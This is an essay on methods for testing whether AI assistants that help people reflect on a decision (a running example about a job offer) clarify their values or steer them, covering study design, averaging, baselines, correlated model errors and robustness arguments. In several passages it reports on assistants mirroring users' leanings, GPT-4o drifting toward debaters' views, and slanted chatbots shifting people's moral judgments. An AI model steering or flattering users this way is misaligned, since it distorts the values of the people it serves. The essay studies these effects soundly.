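The choice of helpers determines which assistants the result applies to. If the tester cares only about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the result applies only to those three. If they are meant to represent assistants in general, the tester is treating them as a random sample. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes this assumption about seven AI raters of student writing. But testers usually pick a few well-known models rather than sampling at random, and these may share leanings that a wider selection would not.

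The choice of helpers also affects the size of the helper variance. Three polite assistants with the same instructions will probably give a small one. Adding Lyu and colleagues' committed utilitarian would raise it a lot, but Dana would learn nothing about the assistants she might really use. A sensible ensemble would contain helpers that a reasonable person might choose and that differ from each other as much as possible. It would include models from different companies, one style with open questions and another with summaries, and preferably a human interviewer or a printed set of questions. Because the instructions seem to matter more than the company, Dana would probably learn more from two models with three styles each than from six models with one style.

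Simulated people can help screen the candidate assistants. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares simulated studies with human studies that used the same AI interviewers and topics. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for how much the interviewers asked leading questions, but only 0.60 for how comfortable people felt. This makes sense because a reader can judge from the transcript whether a question is leading, while comfort depends on the person. Averaged over all 12 measures, the correlation was 0.86 when the best models simulated the people and 0.62 when the smallest did. A tester could use such a simulation to drop an assistant that keeps asking leading questions, but not to predict what Dana would say she values.

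Each additional helper per person raises the relative coefficient by less than the one before. With the illustrative variances, the coefficient is 0.51 with one helper, 0.68 with two, 0.76 with three, 0.84 with five and 0.91 with ten. Dana's conversation took forty minutes, so five would take more than three hours. With two weeks between conversations, they would be spread over eight weeks, and she would carry more and more from each conversation into the next. Two or three helpers per person is probably the practical limit.

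Three helpers in total are too few, however, to show how much helpers differ. It is like estimating how much people's heights vary after measuring three people. If helpers' effects follow a bell curve, the 90 percent confidence interval for the helper variance would run from about a third of the estimate to more than 19 times it, even with unlimited participants. With ten helpers, the interval would run from about half the estimate to 2.7 times it.

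A study could compare twelve helpers by randomly assigning two of them to each participant, so that nobody spends more than an hour and a half talking. Adding AI helpers costs little, since a new configuration needs no training or salary. But 200 prompts written for the same model are not 200 independent interviewers, and treating them as independent would bring back the false precision of the one-assistant study.

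### Averages that nobody stated

Averaging Dana's answers from several conversations is harmless if they differ only by noise, but otherwise it can misrepresent her. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.2 on her career with two helpers and 0.8 with two others. She would turn the job down in the first two conversations and accept it with little hesitation in the others. The average is 0.5, which suggests that career and home matter equally to her, but she never said that and might reject it if asked.

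The universe score has the same weakness, since it is also an average over helpers. We can use generalizability theory to estimate how precisely we have measured that average, but not to determine whether Dana would recognize it as her view.

Combining rankings can go wrong in another way. Suppose three helpers lead Dana to these orders:

- Helper A: partner, salary, friends
- Helper B: salary, friends, partner
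- Helper C: friends, partner, salary

Two of Dana's three rankings put her partner above her salary, two put her salary above her friends, and two put her friends above her partner. Combining the rankings by majority therefore produces a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent on its own. Scoring the positions (three points for first place, two for second, one for third) gives a three-way tie, which hides the disagreement.

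Merging free text is riskier because the result reads so well. If a tester asked a language model to combine four of Dana's cards, two about protecting her partner's home and two about not giving up her ambitions, the model might well produce something like "a balanced life in which love and work support each other." Dana might approve this, since it is inoffensive and would fit almost anyone with a job and a partner, but she couldn't use it to decide whether to take the job.

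The tester should therefore keep every card and report the spread along with any average. If there is room for only one card, blind coders can choose the one of Dana's cards that is closest to the others, so the record at least contains something she wrote. When her cards split evenly into two groups, no card is typical, and the tester should record both groups.

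## Is the answer given without an assistant the right yardstick?

The case for an unaided baseline is that it can reveal a shift common to all the assistants, which comparisons between them miss. Suppose Dana gives her career a weight of 0.2 when she writes alone and 0.6 after talking to any of twelve assistants. Comparing the assistants would show no difference, but comparing her aided and unaided answers would show a shift of 0.4.

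Her answer moved, but the comparison doesn't reveal which of the two is better. Write c for the weight Dana would settle on with adequate information and reflection. Then

V(h) − V(0) = (V(h) − c) − (V(0) − c)

We measure the error in the assisted answer minus the error in the unaided answer. If c is 0.2, all twelve assistants led her to an answer that was off by 0.4. If c is 0.6, her unaided answer undervalued her career and all twelve helped her correct it. The data are the same in both cases, so the tester needs some idea of how accurate unaided answers usually are.

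### What people miss when they write alone

People writing alone forget a lot of what matters to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and list every objective relevant to the choice. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 objectives and marked which ones matched something they had already written.

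The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average, and 7.6 of these were missing from their own lists. When they ranked the items by importance, 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. The students missed these items even though they had already made this decision in real life.

The master list may have put ideas into people's heads, since it is easy to tick "personal growth potential" and few people would say it doesn't matter to them. But this is unlikely to explain everything. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that people came up with more objectives of the same quality when they were challenged to do better and warned that important ones were missing, although such a warning doesn't supply any objectives. Category names also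 helped, and sample objectives helped less.

Even when people know what they want, they may describe it badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 US adults make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries, with real money at stake. Participants could look back at their choices while writing. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these from different information:

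| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Compared with knowing nothing, having the instructions improved the predictions by 6 points, and having the choices improved them by 9. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, provided the choices weren't easy. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which probably gave the choices some advantage. But Claude's descriptions were also text, and Claude had written them from the same choices that participants could see. So the problem was mostly that people struggled to put their preferences into words.

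People whose choices followed a less simple pattern had more trouble. Someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger one when the chances are 25 and 20 percent. Under standard theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the choice. The instructions did about as well as the choices for people who never switched in this way, but fell further behind with each switch. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more to explain. Dana may too, although weighing a partner against a salary is very different from choosing between lotteries.

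Participants also couldn't tell which method represented them better. They had to hand their decisions either to the AI that had their choices or to the one that had their instructions. Among those for whom the two AIs differed in accuracy, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. If a tester showed Dana her unaided card and an assisted one and asked which was more like her, her answer might not be much more reliable than theirs.

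These results favor using an assistant to help with wording, but the choice of assistant still matters. When GPT-5.4 made predictions from its own descriptions, it got 71 percent right, no better than with people's own instructions. With Claude's descriptions, it got 74 percent right.

### Preferences that need more than a question

Some preferences can't appear on a blank page because the person doesn't yet know enough to have them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose a model of this called CoPref, for "co-constructed preferences." It borrows three categories from information economics:

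- Search features need only a question. A shopper knows their budget and can state it.
- Experience features need examples. Many people can't say which neckline they like until they see a few.
- Credence features need an explanation. Someone who has never heard of lyocell can't prefer it to viscose.

Dana's job offer could contain all three. She knows how often she wants to see her parents. She may have to look at some apartments in the other city before she knows how she feels about living there. And if the contract bars her from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves, she can't have a view on that until someone explains what it would mean for her.

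Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, material and shoulder style, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after reading an explanation.

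However, Saracay and colleagues counted any non-empty answer as a preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations. A participant who read that wool is warm and lasts for years might write "wool," but the same person might have written "acrylic" after reading about prices and washing instructions. Either answer would count as a success, so the 85 and 75 percent show only that people could give an answer after the help, not that the preference was their own.

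The CoPref model can't represent this problem, because each simulated shopper has a target item and any preference the shopper forms automatically matches it. An agent can fail to teach the shopper something, but it can't persuade them to want the wrong item.

An assistant shouldn't get credit just for keeping a person's answer close to the one they would give without it. Saracay and colleagues ran five language models with these simulated shoppers, and none of the models explained anything unprompted, so the shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on an explanation. An assistant that asks Dana only about what she already knows would leave her answer almost unchanged, and she might sign the contract without knowing about the clause.

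### Answers with no opinion behind them

People who have no opinion on a question often answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers "non-attitudes." Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the human ratings used to train AI models contain many of them. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

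Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in that dataset where someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures of measurement (such as careless reading) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on judging whether an exchange gives people anything to have a preference about, which is easy for a greeting and harder for a moral question.

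Errors like these might not cancel out when we average many people's unaided answers. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. The gap could also arise because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the average baseline depends on whether the tester includes the inconsistent people.

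Dana will therefore answer a form that requires an answer, whether or not she has a view. The baseline questionnaire should let her write "I haven't decided," and the tester should count people who do so separately. The assistant has overturned a stated view if someone goes from "my partner comes first" to "my career comes first." If they were undecided at first, it may have helped them decide or decided for them, but it hasn't overturned anything they had said.

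### End-of-life decisions with and without AI

In advance care planning, people specify which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, and many need help with both facts and values. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for this with three assistants based on GPT-4o. One interviews users about their values, one answers medical questions from material that physicians checked, and one goes through the consequences of each option.

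Twelve people aged 26 to 73 used the site both with and without the assistants, in varying order. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without. They rated the assisted version higher for exploring their values, for the completeness of their knowledge and for their confidence in deciding, and 11 of the 12 preferred it overall.

One participant said that without the assistants they would probably have accepted all treatments. After learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds, they refused all of them. This seems to be exactly what the help was for, but it would count as a huge distortion if we took the unaided answer as the truth. My only reservation is that they refused every treatment, since the success rate of resuscitation has little bearing on whether to accept antibiotics. They had also read other answers on the site, though, so they may have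 had good reasons to refuse the other treatments.

The study didn't measure whether the assistants changed people's decisions in general, whether the decisions lasted, or whether they fitted people's values better. Everyone decided twice, once with the assistants and once without, but Hsu and colleagues report no comparison of the two.

The measured outcomes are hard to interpret. One participant lost confidence because the assistants made them realize how little they understood, which counts against the assistants on a confidence scale but may have been good for the participant. Another said the conversation made them want to reply quickly and they reflected more without it. Longer answers don't necessarily reflect more thought, either, since a third participant said that without the assistants they reflected but were less inclined to write it down.

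### Choosing what people do instead

"Without an assistant" can mean several things, and each gives a different V(0).

| What people do instead | What it has in common with the assisted conversation | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a blank page | The question | Time, effort, information, follow-up questions and the assistant's leanings |
| Think and write alone for as long as the conversation takes | The question, time and some of the effort | Information, follow-up questions and the assistant's leanings |
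| Read a fixed list of considerations, then write for the same time | The question, time and much of the information | Follow-up questions, personal tailoring and the assistant's leanings |
| Talk to a human listener with the same instructions | The question, time, conversation and follow-up questions | Differences between the human's and the assistant's knowledge, manner and leanings |

An answer given without an assistant is the purest control in the sense that nobody else influences it, but people answering alone also forget half their objectives. This control is useful for measuring how much an assistant changes the answer in total, but poor for working out why.

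Extra time can have a large effect by itself. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, combine surveys about cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Mozambique, Vietnam and Bangladesh. Some people said during the interview whether they would buy a vaccine at a given price, and others had a night to think. Those who had the extra night were willing to pay about 40 percent less and were more certain of their answers. In the Vietnamese study, *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (2007), they also made fewer choices that contradicted each other.

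But most people used the night to consult their spouse or family, so they had more than extra time. Cook and colleagues list six other possible explanations, including that people felt less pressure to please the interviewer and thought harder about their budget. To isolate the effect of time, a tester has to keep people from looking things up or talking to anyone. In the protocol for Dana's decision, the tester could do this by supervising the group that wrote alone.

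A fixed list supplies considerations without adapting to the person, but whoever writes it still decides what goes on it. Rahman and colleagues based their control text on the assistants' own output. A list compiled from what people in Dana's position say mattered to them would be more independent. The easiest improvement on the blank page may be Bond and colleagues' warning, which gets people to search their memories again without telling them what to find.

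Talking to a human is the best match for talking to an assistant, but people also adjust their answers for a human listener. Cook and colleagues describe a Philippine study of reef protection in which people who filled in the form on their own offered about half as much money as people who answered an interviewer. Lienhoop and MacMillan, in *Contingent Valuation*, watched people answer a survey about wilderness and found that time pressure and low motivation kept those interviewed one-to-one from considering their preferences carefully. People in group sessions were more engaged.

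Relatives can be useful listeners, but they may also have an interest in the answer. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about a patient who said nothing during an advance care consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions. It emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient changed the decision. The questions seem to have clarified what the patient wanted, though a family's shock is also a form of pressure.

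With enough participants, a tester can use several controls at once. Suppose the tester randomly assigns people like Dana to four groups, and their average weight on career is 0.2 with a blank page, 0.3 after writing alone for forty minutes, 0.5 after reading a list and writing for the same time, and 0.6 after talking to an assistant. Then 0.1 of the total change of 0.4 comes from the time and effort, 0.2 from the list, and 0.1 from whatever the conversation adds. That last 0.1 may come from the assistant's suggestions, but it could also come from good follow-up questions. How far the tester can trust the 0.2 depends on the quality of the list.

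### People who have already asked an AI

A person can write alone and still repeat what an assistant told them last week. Dana might have discussed the offer with ChatGPT during her two weeks of indecision, and she may have picked up its way of framing such decisions long before. If assistants push people 0.4 towards their careers and past use has already moved Dana by 0.3, a new conversation may move her by only 0.1. The tester would then report a small helper effect because the baseline already included most of the assistant's influence.

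We don't know how often this happens. The shift in the three-assistant experiment faded within the session, which is some reason to doubt that such effects build up, but nobody has measured the effects of years of regular use. People do use AI in studies where they aren't supposed to. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into instructions they were supposed to write themselves, though pasting doesn't prove that an AI wrote the text. They also found a smaller gap between choices and instructions among people who were more comfortable with AI. Practice with AI may have taught these people to describe their preferences, or they may be better at writing instructions.

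A tester should at least ask people whether they have already discussed the decision with an AI, and preferably recruit them before they do. Comparing regular AI users with people who never use it won't reveal much about AI's influence, because the two groups also differ in age, work and many other ways. Asking a randomly chosen half of regular users to stop for a month would be better, if they complied, though a month without AI might not undo what they had learned from it.

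### When a change should worry us

Whether a change from the baseline is a problem depends on what the person had already decided and what they were told before answering again. Suppose Dana writes alone that her partner comes first. An assistant then explains the clause about competitors, she realizes that the new job could leave her stuck, and she feels more strongly about staying. If the explanation is accurate and a printed one has the same effect on people like her, the assistant did what she wanted. If all the assistants move people the same way here, the tester shouldn't count that against them, because the clause is bad for nearly everyone.

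A switch from "my partner comes first" to "my career comes first" would be more worrying if Dana made it after a conversation in which she learned nothing new. She may have remembered something, as the MBA students did, but then she should be able to say what it was. If she can't, and people who write alone for forty minutes or talk to a human don't make the same switch, the assistant's emphasis is the most likely cause.

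Dana's later choices provide another check. Ellis and Huang could tell that Claude's descriptions were better than people's own because Claude's better predicted the choices people later made without help. A tester could likewise compare how well Dana's two cards predict her answers to a set of cases she works through alone some days later. If the assisted card predicts them better, that is evidence that it captured more of what she cares about, though the conversation could have influenced those answers too. It therefore helps to include some choices she made before the conversation, provided the assistant hasn't since told her anything that would give her good reason to choose differently.

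## If different helpers lead to the same values, does that show clarification?

Suppose Dana talks to three assistants about the job, two weeks apart, and blind coders decide that her three cards all express the same value: her life with her partner comes first. Scientists often rightly trust a result when several instruments agree, provided the instruments would make different mistakes. AI assistants may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement may not show that Dana held this value all along.

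### The argument from robustness

The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how scientists have long used several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. If a tape measure, a laser and someone's paces all give a room's length as four meters, the best explanation is that the room is that long, since a stretched tape, a faulty laser and a short stride are unlikely to produce the same error.

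Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, made a related argument about mathematical models. Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models still lead to similar results, those results are likely to come from the biology rather than from any one model's simplifications.

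He wanted to know whether species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. His first model had a few separate environments, and his second had a continuous range of them. The two models agreed, but both worked out what would be best for the population and ignored genetics. So he added a third model with one gene in two variants, which supported the same result. The third model was valuable because it dropped an assumption that the first two shared.

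Levins also gives a case in which agreement misleads. In a standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can grow, and K is the largest population the environment can sustain. When K fluctuates, the equation implies that a higher r leads to a smaller average population. A model of many predator and prey species gives the same result. But in both models a high r also makes the population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody intended when defining r. Subtracting a term px for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. With a constant K, for instance, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is higher.

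Two assistants could share an unintended feature. For example, if both ask people what they would miss by leaving but not what they would miss by staying, both will lead many people to stay.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object that comparing models with one another is a nonempirical form of confirmation, which works only in unusual circumstances. Agreement among the models would guarantee that a result is true if they covered every possibility, but they almost never do. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, considers this critique as forceful as Levins's defense. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues more narrowly that a result can hold under every change the modelers try and still be false, because all the models share a false component.

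The first part of this objection doesn't fully apply to Dana, because comparing her conversations is an empirical test of what she says under different conditions. The worry about a shared false component applies in full. It is arguably worse for Dana, because an assistant can change what she values, whereas a tape measure can't change the length of the room.

### Four values and three helpers

Bayesian accounts of robustness quantify how strongly varied evidence supports a conclusion. According to Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, they typically appeal to probabilistic independence to explain why varied evidence gives stronger support.

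Suppose Dana's answer can be one of four things: her partner, her career, money or her friends. Under clarification, she would settle on one of them after proper thought, and each conversation leads her to it with probability 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over the other three. The probability that all three conversations produce the same answer is

0.8³ + 3 × (0.2/3)³ ≈ 0.51

Under independent suggestion, each helper pushes her towards a value of its own, which is equally likely to be any of the four, and she always goes along with it. The probability of agreement is then

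4 × (1/4)³ = 0.0625

So agreement is about 8 times as likely under clarification as under independent suggestion. With this likelihood ratio, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 89 percent confident that the helpers clarified Dana's values.

Now suppose the helpers might have learned the same leaning. With probability 0.6 they all push towards the same value, and otherwise they push independently. The probability of agreement under suggestion becomes

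0.6 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.625

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.51 / 0.625 ≈ 0.8. The same three matching cards now count slightly against clarification, and the confidence of someone who started at 50 percent drops to 45.

The value of 0.8 for an honest conversation is fairly realistic. It implies that two conversations with the same helper would give different answers about 35 percent of the time, and people who compared the same chatbot replies twice gave different answers 32 percent of the time. But the comparison is a bit unfair, because it assumes that honest conversations sometimes miss while a shared push always succeeds. If pushes miss as often as honest conversations do, the probability of agreement under suggestion is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.33. The ratio is then about 1.5, so agreement favors clarification again, though only weakly.

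Adding more helpers doesn't solve this. Let s be the probability that the helpers share a push if they are influencing Dana at all. Provided that a shared push produces agreement at least as reliably as clarification does,

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/s

however many helpers agree. If s is 0.6, even a hundred matching cards can't push the ratio above 1.7. To reach 10, the tester needs some other reason to believe that s is at most 0.1.

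The tester therefore has to look for specific causes that could make helpers agree, and choose new helpers to rule them out, much as Levins added a gene. Harris discusses a similar proposal by Jonah Schupbach, who treats robustness analysis as a form of explanatory reasoning.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If different helpers push people toward the same values, the most obvious reason would be that AI models resemble one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same one 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared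 with 13 percent for random choice.

We can convert this roughly into s by supposing that two wrong models either share an error, with probability s, or guess separately. On the first leaderboard, s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.6, so s = 0.4. On the second, s is about 0.34. These numbers come from exam questions and may partly reflect wrong answers that would tempt people too, so they aren't estimates for Dana's case. But given them, it's hard to assume that s is below 0.1 just because the assistants have different names.

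Choosing assistants from different companies may help only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with a one standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy going with 5 to 6 more points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while accuracy mattered less. On both leaderboards, more accurate models had more similar errors, so a tester may have trouble finding three good assistants that make different mistakes.

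A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows even more overlap. When language models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but it was often outvoted. If assistants misjudge people in the same way, the one card that differs from Dana's others might be the right one.

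Assistants that help people reflect write free text, where similarity is harder to judge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In one case, two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang, Chai and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give real diversity.

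Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that randomly paired responses are too easy a comparison, because most pairs answer different requests. Even responses to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

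If someone sends Dana's opening message to several assistants, two of the replies could score 0.75 because both mention a job, a partner and another city, and still push her in opposite directions.

Counting ideas can also reveal concentration. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them, so couldn't use them as a baseline. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar to each other than people's are.

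Instructions can make models somewhat less likely to converge on the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of what most language models would write and then do something else, or to play a poet who avoids clichés. With these prompts, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and twice as many responses expressed no single clear idea. A tester could use similar instructions to get assistants that raise less obvious considerations, but should check that they are still useful to talk to.

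None of this measures influence on anyone's values. The closest evidence is still the experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people's stated values in nearly the same direction.

### Assistants that agree with Dana

Mirroring, a helper's tendency to repeat and endorse the leaning the user has already shown, can lead different assistants to the same answer even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose Dana leans 55 to 45 towards staying and mentions this in her opening message. Three assistants that mirror her will all help her conclude that she should stay. Her answer will also match her unaided baseline, so comparing the two won't reveal the mirroring.

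This is a problem even though the leaning was Dana's, because its direction came from her mood that day and the assistants then made her certain of it. If she had written the message after a wonderful interview with the new firm, she might have leaned 55 to 45 the other way, and the same three assistants would have agreed that her career comes first.

Even a chatbot instructed to disagree with someone tends to move toward that person's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), people debated GPT-4o on controversial questions, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Each person first gave an opinion, and GPT-4o argued against it for at least ten minutes. The researchers then asked the model for its own rating, with the conversation as context, and found that it had moved by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. In a second group, where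 the model also had details such as the person's age, occupation and earlier opinions, the rating moved by about 1.5 points.

In the first group, the average gap between person and chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7. Across both groups, the chatbot's position moved more than the person's in over half of the conversations, usually ending closer to neutral rather than on the person's side. The chatbot's position shifted after about 40 percent of the messages in which people gave a logical argument, told a personal story or appealed to emotion. Dana's messages would probably contain all three.

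The size of the shift is uncertain because the researchers took the chatbot's starting position from its instructions and asked it for a rating only at the end. If GPT-4o would have rated itself less extreme than its instructions at the start, part of the 1.2-point difference existed before the debate. The researchers also didn't compare the result with a chatbot that debated someone who gave no arguments. Still, the larger shift with personal details suggests that accommodating the user plays some part, although the difference between the two groups is small.

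People's opinions changed only 0.1 to 0.2 points more than in a control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot may still have had an influence, since the control group read a statement that also argued against their views.

To find out how much agreement comes from mirroring, a tester can change which way Dana leans in her opening message. One version says she leans towards staying, one says she leans towards leaving, and one gives only the facts. If an assistant mostly asks about home after the first version and mostly about work after the second, it is mirroring.

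A longer study could also randomly assign people to open with their own message or a neutral one written by the tester. If two helpers agree much more often after people's own messages, the leanings in those messages probably explain some of the agreement. But part of the difference could be legitimate, because people's messages also contain facts about their lives that a good assistant should use.

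Dana's memory is another reason for her cards to match. Suppose that in the second and third conversations she simply repeats her first answer half of the time. Under independent suggestion, the probability that all three answers agree rises from 0.06 to 0.39:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25)² ≈ 0.39

Under clarification, the probability rises from 0.51 to about 0.70. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70 / 0.39 ≈ 1.8, compared with 8 if she had forgotten everything. Asking her whether she remembers her earlier card would help a little.

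### Helpers that lean in opposite directions

Helpers may all push people toward the same values, so the tester can instruct them to push in different directions. One assistant is told to emphasize the case for Dana's career, and another the case for staying with her partner. If she reaches the same value with both, a shared push is a much less plausible explanation for the agreement.

In the example with four values, suppose that pressure makes it slightly harder for Dana to reach her own answer, so each conversation leads to it with probability 0.7 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. The two conversations agree with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. If she has no view of her own, suppose each helper gets her to adopt its preferred value with probability 0.8, and she is equally likely to choose any of the other three otherwise. She then gives the same answer twice with probability

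2 × 0.8 × 0.067 + 2 × 0.067² ≈ 0.12

The likelihood ratio is 0.52 / 0.12, or roughly 4.5. Two opposed helpers are therefore more informative than any number of similar ones when s is 0.6.

The assistants have to follow their instructions, however. If the assistant told to argue for Dana's career gives way when she describes her Sunday mornings at home, she has in effect talked to two assistants that favor staying. GPT-4o's behavior in the debates suggests this could easily happen. Blind coders should therefore rate the slant of each transcript, including the last few messages, and the tester should check that both assistants can move undecided people.

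People can also resist a push because it annoys them. In the earlier study of defense spending, many people who disagreed with a slanted chatbot hardened their position. Suppose Dana leans slightly towards staying. The assistant arguing for staying would encourage her, and the one arguing for leaving might irritate her into the same answer. Her two cards would match although neither conversation had clarified anything. Comparing how certain she was before and after each conversation might reveal this. Asking for her reasons also helps, because someone who has only hardened their position may have no new ones.

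A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. If Dana gives in to both assistants, her values are easy to sway, but a patient assistant asking open questions might still have helped her work out what she wanted. Opposed helpers test how well a value holds up under pressure, which is only one sign that it is her own. The tester should get her consent to talk to assistants that may be biased, and afterwards explain to her how both were instructed, because it would be wrong to leave her with whatever the last one talked her into. Since warnings didn't undo the effect of biased autocomplete, this part would be safer with people making an invented decision, although they would also have less of a view to defend.

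### Different people should still get different answers

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that agreement between methods isn't enough to show that a test measures what it should. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). If two shyness questionnaires correlate at 0.6 with each other, but each also correlates at 0.6 with an intelligence questionnaire, their agreement is weak evidence that they measure shyness.

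Suppose people talk to two assistants, A and B, and after each conversation rate how much career and adventure matter to them. Their career ratings after talking to A should correlate strongly with their career ratings after talking to B. If career and adventure ratings correlate even more strongly after talking to the same assistant, that assistant may be linking the two values, perhaps by telling everyone who mentions ambition that they sound bold.

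The same reasoning applies to differences between people. Suppose 200 people with decisions like Dana's talk to both assistants, and 70 percent get matching cards. The tester then shuffles the cards and compares Dana's card from A with a stranger's card from B.

| Cards compared | First possible result | Second possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, A and B | 70% match | 70% match |
| Different people, A and B | 20% match | 65% match |

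In the first result, the agreement is mostly specific to the person. In the second, almost any two people get the same card, so we learn very little about Dana from Dana's matching cards.

Most people in this situation may really put their partner first, so the second result doesn't prove suggestion. The tester can compare it with the cards people wrote alone at the beginning. If different people's cards matched 20 percent of the time before the conversations and 65 percent afterwards, the conversations made people more alike, and the tester should find out why. People may all have learned the same important fact.

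Shuffled cards can reveal an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, but like the variance comparisons, this check would miss a push that affects everyone equally. The tester still needs opposed helpers or a human listener to look for such a push.

### What Dana does later

If an assistant clarified Dana's values, one might expect the clarified version to last and to show in her later choices.

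Persistence alone is weak evidence of clarification, because the moral judgments people formed with slanted chatbots also lasted two weeks. A value that disappears overnight is more informative. If Dana put her career first on Monday evening and her partner first on Tuesday morning, with nothing new to consider, her Monday answer probably wasn't settled. But she may have understood something on Monday and forgotten it, so the tester should ask her to explain the change before counting it as a failure.

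Predicting later choices is a better test in principle, since Dana makes those choices without help. But people's stated priorities often predict their choices poorly, even when the statements are sincere. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. A statistical model that treated everyone alike put two responses in the order a person preferred 65.8 percent of the time.

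Chen and colleagues added information about the individual to see how much better the predictions became:

| Change to the prediction method | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with measured features of the responses | −0.23 |
| The person's own ratings in other conversations, used to estimate what they reward | −0.02 |
| The person's requests for things like shorter or longer answers | +0.13 |
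| A better model of what people in general prefer, with no personal information | +1.11 |

In the PRISM data, which are ratings of chatbot responses, no personal information improved accuracy by more than 0.13 points. People's life values may predict their choices better. Still, this result suggests that Dana's card could be right even if it improved a tester's predictions by only a tenth of a point.

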